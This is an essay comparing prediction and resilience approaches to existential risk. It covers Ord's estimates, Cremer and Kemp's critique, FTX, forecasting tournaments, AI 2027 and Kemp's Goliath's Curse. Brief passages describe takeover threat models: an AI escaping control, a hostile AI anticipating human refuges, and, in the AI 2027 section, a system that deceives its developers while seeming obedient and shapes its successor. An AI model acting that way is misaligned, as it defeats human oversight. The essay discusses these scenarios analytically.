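# Prediction versus resilience in existential risk studies since 2021

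## The two methods and where they stood in 2021

Existential risk studies is the field that examines existential risks and how to reduce them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. The field took shape after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published several papers on the subject in the early 2000s, and by 2021 most of it was based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

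Much of its money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Many people in that movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists consider extinction far worse than the deaths it would cause, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

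Researchers disagree about how to work on existential risks. In the prediction approach, they name specific catastrophes, estimate the probability of each and try to prevent it. In the resilience approach, they try to reduce the damage that many different shocks, including unforeseen ones, could do to society.

### The prediction approach

Researchers start by listing hazards, the events or processes that could cause harm, such as an asteroid, a nuclear war, an engineered virus, or an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. They then estimate how likely each hazard is to cause an existential catastrophe within some period, often a century. They rank the hazards by expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability) and work on whatever seems likely to reduce expected loss the most.

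The best-known example is *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6 and gave a figure for each hazard, among them these:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI that does not act on human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen hazards of human origin | 1 in 30 |
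| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid strike | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The evidence behind these figures differs a great deal. Natural hazards have a long track record. Ord pointed out in an interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*) that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk must be much lower. For AI, which has no such record, Ord multiplied two judgements to get 10%: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

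Once the numbers are in place, hazards are easy to rank. Every existential catastrophe would destroy roughly the same thing, humanity's whole future, so hazards differ mainly in their probability and in how far effort can change it. A programme that removed a tenth of Ord's AI risk would lower the total risk by one percentage point, while one that eliminated the asteroid risk would lower it by 0.0001 of a point. On these figures, the AI programme is worth ten thousand times as much.

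Ord asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude of his estimates, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size would not change the ranking of AI above climate change: if the AI figure is divided by three and the climate figure multiplied by three, AI is still about eleven times riskier. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a friendly commentary on the book, raises the possibility of errors of ten to fifty times. If the AI figure were ten times too high and the climate figure ten times too low, the two risks would be equal, and with errors of fifty times climate change would be well ahead. Nobody can settle the matter by checking Ord's past accuracy on such events, because there are too few of them and most are too far in the future. In *The Precipice Revisited*, in February 2024, Ord said that none of his four main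 figures had changed much.

The commentary also notes that Ord rated unforeseen hazards as highly as engineered pandemics. Nobody can plan to prevent a hazard that nobody has thought of, so anyone who accepts his figures has a reason to fund broad measures, such as better institutions, alongside targeted ones.

### The resilience approach

This approach comes from disaster research, where researchers often say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to that research for effective altruists and forecasters, explains the approach with the example of an earthquake that strikes a village. The earthquake is the hazard. Exposure means the people and systems in the hazard's way, here a village built in an earthquake zone. A vulnerability is a feature of a society that makes the hazard more harmful, such as poorly built houses or the lack of a warning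 system. The response is what people do just before, during and after the event, and it can save lives or make things worse.

A researcher who works this way looks for weaknesses that would turn many different hazards into catastrophes, asks who depends on the systems that would fail, considers how people would respond, and then tries to fix the weaknesses that recur most often. Cooke illustrates the reason with an invented case. Climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation drive a group of terrorists to steal the means of making several pathogens, which they release at airports. Humanity dies out, largely because dysfunctional governments fail to respond in time. Classifying this case as "synthetic biology" would hide most of the points at which somebody could have stopped it.

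Disaster researchers sometimes condense the model into a formula, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. AI safety researchers use it too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) illustrates it with a car journey, where driving slower reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, so the formula is a checklist rather than a way to calculate a probability.

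### What each method recommends for AI

If a government worried about AI asked both camps for a plan, the prediction camp would identify the most dangerous scenario, probably an AI system that escapes human control, and try to make it less likely. Under its plan, the government would fund research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and perhaps restrict the development of models that fail those tests.

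Advocates of resilience would ask what a serious AI failure would disrupt. They would want backup procedures for electricity, payments and communications, several independent suppliers for essential services, and emergency teams that can work when the main networks are down. Many of these measures would also help after a cyberattack or a solar storm. Some policies belong to both plans. For example, keeping AI systems away from power grid controls reduces exposure and closes off one route to catastrophe.

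Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the relation between the two plans in terms of probability:

P(existential outcome through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given that catastrophe)

Prevention mainly lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while resilience mainly lowers the chance that humanity never recovers from one. If the first chance is 10% and the second is 20%, the existential risk is 10% × 20% = 2%. Halving either chance reduces the risk to 1% (5% × 20% or 10% × 10%).

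This is the multiplication rule for probabilities, which holds whether or not the two factors share causes. But halving one factor halves the risk only if the other stays the same. Suppose the government cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but only by preventing catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered anyway. The second factor then rises from 20% to 40%, and the existential risk is still 2%. The relation also leaves out existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, for instance if people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for such cases.

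The relation also implies that money spent on resilience is wasted when the second factor is close to 1 and nothing can lower it. Only prevention helps then. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg worked this out with three factors in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020): the probability that a hazard causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global, and that the global catastrophe kills everyone. In their example, a large asteroid strike is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so spending on stopping the spread achieves little. The money is better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food supplies for survivors. Where every factor can be lowered, they recommend spreading a large budget across all of them, because the cheap improvements to any one soon run out.

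### The criticism in "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised its methods in *Democratising Risk*. They named the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and said it rests on transhumanism (the view that there is value in humans developing into posthuman beings), total utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the greatest total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh the interests of people alive today).

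Cremer and Kemp had some evidence that this outlook dominated. In May 2021 two of Bostrom's founding papers had 1,046 citations between them. A 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which proposed analysing existential risk through hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is rough, and the older papers had years longer to collect citations. Funding was concentrated too. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given $196 million to work on risks from AI (not all of it existential) and $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks.

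Much of the paper is about ethics, but Cremer and Kemp also object that most books in the field treat a risk as if it were the same thing as a hazard. Ord, for instance, considers supervolcanoes, yet a much smaller eruption could have catastrophic effects if it hit infrastructure on which the rest of the world depends. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this habit comes from a belief that technology cannot be stopped, since there seems little point in asking how to avoid exposure to dangerous inventions that are coming anyway. They cite the 1976 treaty on the hostile use of environmental modification as a counterexample, because it seems to have curtailed research on weather as a weapon.

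Cremer and Kemp also think the field's categories are arbitrary. Ord separates direct existential risks from "risk factors", which only make other risks worse. Cremer and Kemp argue that a hazard counts as direct when somebody can tell a complete story in which it kills everyone, and that such stories are easiest to tell about technologies that do not exist yet, so AI ranks above climate change partly because there is less evidence to constrain the story. They would ask how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, instead of whether it is an existential risk. The boundary between existential and merely catastrophic risk is no firmer. Some definitions of a global catastrophe require the death of a tenth of humanity, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, roughly a hundredth of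 that.

Another problem is false precision. A figure like 1 in 6 looks scientific to a lay reader, but nobody knows how to test it, and journalists repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction when Ord meant something broader. The wider argument over how far to trust forecasters came later, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Expected value calculations make the problem worse, because if the future could hold astronomically many people, even a minuscule probability of losing it outweighs almost any present good. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Defenders usually answer that the risk from AI is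 not tiny. That is a fair reply if one trusts the estimates, but the analysis behind them is still thin. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative and is hard to use for setting priorities.

Cremer and Kemp's last complaint, which has the most direct consequences for policy, is that the field neglects response risk, the danger created by an attempt to reduce another danger. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance, with wearable cameras and microphones for every citizen, as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. A government that adopted the idea could create a permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died under governments with more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. On AI, they criticise Ord for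 recommending research into aligned general-purpose AI rather than a moratorium, since the research may hasten the technology he fears most. A moratorium also has response risks, as does an emergency plan meant to build resilience, and they accept that every approach has to deal with the problem.

They want the field to state its assumptions openly, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and put its policy proposals before ordinary citizens. They do not call for abandoning prediction, and write, "We do not at all recommend that hazards should no longer be studied."

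### The replies

Some effective altruists replied that the field's priorities do not depend on the techno-utopian outlook. Someone could reject transhumanism, want eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give each future generation only 1% of the weight of the present one. With lifespans of 80 years, that future contains 1,250 populations, which together still count for about twelve times as much as everyone now alive. Such a person would want to prevent extinction about as urgently as Bostrom does, if the risk is anywhere near Ord's figures. We think this reply succeeds against the charge that the priorities depend on a fringe morality. It does not answer the complaint about method, because a person can care a great deal about extinction and still doubt that a table of hazards is the way to find out what will cause it.

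Readers also asked whether the two sides disagreed about much beyond framing and emphasis. Their doubt was partly justified. A year before "Democratising Risk", Cotton-Barratt and colleagues at Oxford, the home of the supposed orthodoxy, had already treated resilience as a separate layer of defence and bad global governance as a risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a growing body of work that explains existential risk through interacting social and political weaknesses. The criticism that the field centres on hazards applies more to its popular books than to its specialist papers.

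Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, had already raised a more serious difficulty for the resilience approach. Baum argued that resilience has largely illusory advantages against unknown threats, even though people need not predict a shock to prepare for it. If they knew nothing about a threat, neither method would help them, and in practice they nearly always know something. The Venetians of the plague years had never heard of bacteria, but they could see that something was spreading the disease, and they quarantined incoming ships. One can describe the quarantine equally well as prevention or as resilience.

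For superintelligent AI, however, Baum thought that humanity could do little to become more resilient to a system vastly more powerful than itself, and that lowering the probability of such a system appearing might achieve more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe one way resilience could fail. Unlike a virus, a hostile AI could work out where people would hide and plan accordingly. In the two-factor relation, the chance of an existential outcome given the catastrophe would then be close to 1.

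This argument is strong when the feared catastrophe is a takeover by a superintelligence. It is much weaker when the danger comes from limited systems that disrupt infrastructure or wear down political institutions, because people can repair such damage. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the proposal to work on human frailty instead of doomsday scenarios. It argues that frailty is a necessary condition of some existential risks from AI but perhaps not all, and that anyone who wants to fund only one kind of work has to explain why society cannot pay for both.

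## The FTX collapse and the dispute over trusting forecasters

FTX was an exchange that held customers' money while they traded cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took up effective altruism as a student and said he would give away almost everything he earned. Before the collapse, Vox's Future Perfect section estimated that the movement had about $26.6 billion behind it and that Bankman-Fried was worth about $12.8 billion. Some of his money went to the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for work on humanity's long-run prospects, including existential risk.

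In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because it had taken the money. *Sadly, FTX*, a chronology of the collapse, describes a balance sheet with billions of dollars in worthless tokens that the company had invented. Bankman-Fried tried to raise about $8 billion to cover the shortfall, failed, and put his companies into bankruptcy. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

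The Future Fund had committed over $160 million in grants in 2022, according to Samo Burja's *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*. On 10 November its whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of them. Existential risk work immediately lost only part of the $160 million, since the fund had already paid some grants and also supported other causes. The field also lost the far larger sum that Bankman-Fried had promised for later years, though that money turned out never to have existed.

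### From a missed fraud to a doubt about method

Within days, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2022), that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be." He therefore doubted that they could predict threats to humanity, which arise in more complex systems and are further off. He also thought that many of those threats come down to hubris and human frailty, so he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in refining the predictions. But in another post he advised readers to treat FTX as only one data point and not to rush to condemn anyone.

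In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a fuller case, "Doing EA Better". They had written most of its 20,000 words before FTX collapsed. They argued that a community's judgement depends less on how well each member reasons than on who belongs to it, who holds power in it and how safely people can disagree. They wrote that effective altruists came from similar backgrounds, deferred to a few leaders and relied on a few funders, so anyone with a fundamental objection had a financial reason to keep quiet.

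Their most telling example was an entry in the movement's own contest for criticism. The entrant warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and did not win a prize. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes the warning, which dates from September 2022. The entrant raised conflicts of interest and damage to the movement's reputation, but did not predict a theft.

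The ten also attacked putting a probability on every belief. People who reason this way start with a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. With plenty of good evidence, two people who start far apart will end up close together. Evidence about human extinction is scarce, so the final figure may be little more than the initial guess.

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay for Vox, Carla Zoe Cremer, co-author of "Democratising Risk", argued that effective altruists had made too little effort to build institutions that would limit the damage when they were wrong. She did not think longtermism or utilitarianism had caused the disaster, and she did not blame anyone for misjudging Bankman-Fried. In February 2022 she had proposed to William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, conflict-of-interest reports, rewards for whistleblowers, a wider range of donors and democratic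 control of grants, but none of these were adopted. She conceded that such measures can fail, since Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had reported conflicts of interest thoroughly and still evaded the rules extensively.

Cremer's remark about forecasts of the far future bears more directly on prediction. If a forecast of a policy's effects in 300 years is wrong, neither the forecaster nor the donors will live to find out, and this would be true even if FTX had been an honest company. Her reforms address bad governance, but a badly governed charity can still be right about AI.

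### Whether insiders should have known

A missed fraud is evidence of bad forecasting only to the extent that good forecasters would have caught it. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a group's forecasters are poor, and that poor forecasters would miss a fraud like this one 95% of the time. If good forecasters would miss it 80% of the time, then after the miss the chance that the group is poor is

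0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

If good forecasters would miss it only 30% of the time, the chance is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

In the first case the observer has learned almost nothing. In the second, Cowen's scepticism looks reasonable.

Jan Kulveit argued for something like the first case in Griffes (2023), a forum thread with the same title as Cremer's essay. The investors Sequoia, Temasek and SoftBank had billions of dollars at stake, examined FTX before investing and still missed the problem. Kulveit thought it would be odd to expect the recipient of a charitable grant to do better. Milan Griffes replied that the investors were a poor benchmark because they were competing for deals in a hot market and had little time to look closely. Prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Burja quotes the FTX executive Nishad Singh as saying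 of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, that "everything was EA to start with." Kulveit answered that this might count against people who had worked at FTX or advised its founder, but not against effective altruists in general.

Kulveit's distinction seems right to us. For the few people who knew Bankman-Fried's businesses well, something near the 30% figure is plausible. Most people who publish probabilities of AI catastrophe never knew those businesses well, so the collapse is weak evidence about their forecasting.

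Other effective altruists objected to the comparison. They argued that detecting a fraud means finding out what one man is hiding, whereas a forecast of AI progress starts from public data on computing power and test scores. They added that effective altruists had never thought to ask how likely an FTX collapse was, rather than studying the question and estimating too low. Apparently no one proposed investigating the Future Fund's own donor when the fund ran a competition for project ideas.

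This argument defends the forecasts people have actually made, but it also partly supports the other side. If intelligent people failed to ask about a danger so close to them, they may be failing to ask about others. Ord had allowed for such dangers with his estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen hazards, and resilience measures are meant to protect against them.

### How forecasters have done on AI

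Forecasts about AI offer a more direct test than FTX does. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. Because no one could be rewarded after human extinction, the organisers scored long-run forecasts by how well participants predicted one another's answers.

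The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

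Months of argument changed few minds. The institute later brought sceptics and worried forecasters together again, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points. One of the best short-term tests the participants could devise was expected to close that gap by about one point.

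By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
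| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four results that all reflect one fast trend are less informative than four independent ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They erred the other way on climate technology, expecting machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but neither they nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

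The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, a result that matters more for the dispute over existential risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) therefore doesn't prove that their 0.38% estimate is too low, but it does remove one reason to prefer it to the experts' 3%.

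Later scorecards mostly show the same error of underestimating AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, compared many groups' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a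 major open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones.

People worried about AI did somewhat better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 survey respondents, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which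 it did.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the most influential forecast of this period. It is a story in which a leading company automates its own AI research during 2027. Each generation of systems helps build the next, and progress that would have taken years takes months. One system works against its developers while appearing to obey them, and begins to shape its successor. The co-authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a long-running forecasting leaderboard. Both warned when presenting the story that they were highly uncertain.

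Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that anyone can make a hazard look important by telling a complete story about it. "AI 2027" is such a story, but it included checkable, dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Todd counted the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined, even though it predicted progress that was too fast, because most others were much too slow.

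The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term refers to AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

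Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

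The forecasters with one of the best records on AI had just been surprised, again because AI moved faster than they expected. Their new dates may be good, since several simple extrapolations all give dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A government could reasonably conclude that very capable AI may arrive soon, but it would be unwise to plan around a particular month.

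### Probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones but object to governments using probabilities of extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Asteroid risk has some of both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model the larger ones. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

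Even people who try to model the risk step by step reach very different answers. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry to a contest the Future Fund held before its collapse, Alex Bates calculated a risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI of about 1.6%. Bates argued that an average is misleading when the probabilities behind it are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred. Ord's figure for AI, which covers a somewhat different outcome, was 10%.

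A good record on other questions would not settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor show why by imagining two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. On a wide mix of questions, they differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and then by less than one percentage point, so luck affects their scores far more than this difference does. If the floor is ε, the expected difference under the logarithmic scoring rule (which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened) is of the order of ε². The number of questions needed to detect it grows as 1/ε⁴, which is about a hundred million when ε = 0.01.

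The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. The obstacle is therefore smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it is still serious because nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction by AI.

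Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They conclude that governments should reject costly restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but does not show that the risk is low.

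Not every decision needs a precise figure. A cheap precaution, such as requiring companies to report serious AI accidents, may be worth taking whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. A ban on advanced AI would impose large and certain costs, so whether it is justified could depend on whether the chance is 3%, 0.38% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against the most expensive policies.

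*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who has been right about AI progress. This is true of forecasts about capabilities, but only part of a catastrophe estimate can be checked this way. Ord's 10% estimate for AI multiplies a 50% chance of superhuman AI by a 20% chance of then losing control. The record since 2022 is a good reason to raise the first number, and raising it to 100% would double his estimate to 20% if the second stayed the same. But benchmark results can't show whether the second number should be 20%, 2% or 60%.

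Lifland and colleagues rely on both numbers when they call for an industry-wide pause. They claim that a superhuman AI researcher is probably a year or so away, and they have a record on such questions. They also claim that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. That may well be correct, but they have to support it with evidence about safety research and company practice, because their success in forecasting capabilities does not show that they are right about safety.

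## Luke Kemp's Goliath's Curse and the case that AI risk is systemic

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can check a forecast of one against past cases. Societies have collapsed many times, though. Luke Kemp, co-author of "Democratising Risk", spent seven years on *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers collapse from the first settlements to the present and ends with what might bring down today's world.

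Kemp complains that studies of global risk tend to become checklists of threats. He considers research on controllable AI useful but short-sighted. Diplomacy in the 1980s helped cut nuclear stockpiles by about 80%, yet countries are now enlarging their arsenals again and competing over algorithms and killer drones. He thinks new dangers will keep replacing the old ones unless people deal with what drives arms races.

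### How a Goliath rises and falls

Kemp avoids the word "civilisation" because he thinks it flatters societies that practised slavery and human sacrifice. He calls these societies Goliaths, after the biblical giant whom David killed with a slingshot. A Goliath is a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, mainly through authority and violence, to control energy and labour. In Rome, the state dominated its subjects, masters dominated slaves, the rich dominated the poor and men dominated women.

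*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes three conditions that help a Goliath grow. The first is a resource that is easy to see, store and steal, such as grain. The second is a weapon that a few people can monopolise, such as a bronze sword. The third is "caged land", which deserts, seas or mountains make hard to leave. Early Egypt met all three, so a farmer who resented the pharaoh's taxes had nowhere to go.

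*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) summarises Kemp's account of how societies fall in four steps. Institutions extract wealth from most of the population, and inequality grows. Inequality then weakens the society as officials become corrupt, members of the elite fight over the top positions, and rulers conquer more than they can hold. Finally, a drought, an epidemic or an invasion destroys a society that might once have survived it. In disaster research terms, the drought is the hazard and inequality is the main vulnerability. The Tyee (2025) points out that Kemp owes much of this to the historian Peter Turchin, who also traces collapse to competition within elites and a widening gap between rich and poor.

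### The evidence and the reviewers

Sources differ on how many cases Kemp studied. Carrington's interview with Kemp, *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025), gives more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. The Irish Times review, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), gives 324 case studies, and Kemp himself describes a dataset of over 300 states. The figures probably refer to different things, since the book also covers settlements that never became states.

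Kemp calls his dataset MOROS, short for "Mortality of States". He compiled it from several sources, including Seshat, a historical database with more than 862 political units. He wanted a broad sample because he thinks earlier writers studied too few cases, and unusual ones. Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, for example, examined five historical cases, four of them small and isolated communities.

The dataset is mainly evidence about how long states last. States lasted 326 years on average, and empires larger than a million square kilometres lasted 155. The risk that a state will end rises for about 200 years and then stays high. But Kemp says that most states ended without a societal collapse, which he defines as a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together.

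The case against inequality therefore depends more on archaeology. At Çatalhöyük, a very early town in what is now Turkey, people lived in similar houses for about a thousand years. Then some houses grew larger, and economists estimate that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later the town was empty. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality preceded decline in almost every case.

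That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because inequality may also have risen in societies that survived. Suppose 90 of 100 societies become more unequal, and 27 of those 90 collapse, along with 3 of the other 10. Rising inequality would then precede 27 of the 30 collapses, even though both groups collapse at the same rate of 30%.

Comparisons between societies are more informative, and Jehn mentions several. Chinese emperors who extracted less from their subjects stayed on the throne longer, and studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine found that societies with wider political participation coped better with catastrophes. These findings support Kemp's view that inequality does damage, but they do not show that it is the main cause of collapse everywhere. The sociologist Stephen Riggins, who reviewed the book for Peace Magazine (*Goliath's Curse*, 2026), thinks Kemp exaggerates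 inequality's influence.

Reviewers and readers also question how much ordinary people gained from collapse. Kemp points out that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. A reader of Jehn's summary replied with a Roman historian's discussion of a larger study. That study confirmed that health improved as the population fell, but found that diet and other living standards had been better under the empire. It attributed Romans' short stature to disease, which spread more easily in dense populations with long-distance trade. On that explanation, greedy rulers had less to do with how short Romans were.

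### Why Kemp fears a modern collapse

Kemp does not think every collapse was a disaster. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. He does not expect similar benefits from a collapse today. He told Carrington that elites fight to keep power when a society breaks up, and that some of them now have nuclear weapons. Most people have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, so they cannot simply go back to farming. The climate shifts that contributed to past collapses were also smaller, usually about 1°C in one region, whereas the world now faces about 3°C.

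The point about dependence has the strongest historical support. Jehn notes that the fall of Rome hurt many people who had lived in the empire for generations, because their regions had specialised in producing goods for trade. Today, when a single state fails, other states and investors usually help to stabilise it, but they could not if the same shock hit them all.

Kemp makes a prediction of his own, putting the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%, according to Peace Magazine. The range is wide, and a global collapse need not mean extinction, but his estimate is as hard to test as Ord's 1 in 6, which Kemp criticised in 2021.

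### AI and Kemp's remedies

Kemp describes AI as one of several hazards created by a few rich and secretive organisations, which he calls "agents of doom". AI also provides new versions of the conditions that let Goliaths grow. Data is a resource that companies can seize and store, a few governments can monopolise autonomous drones, and mass surveillance makes escape harder. Kemp uses the name "Silicon Goliath" for a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

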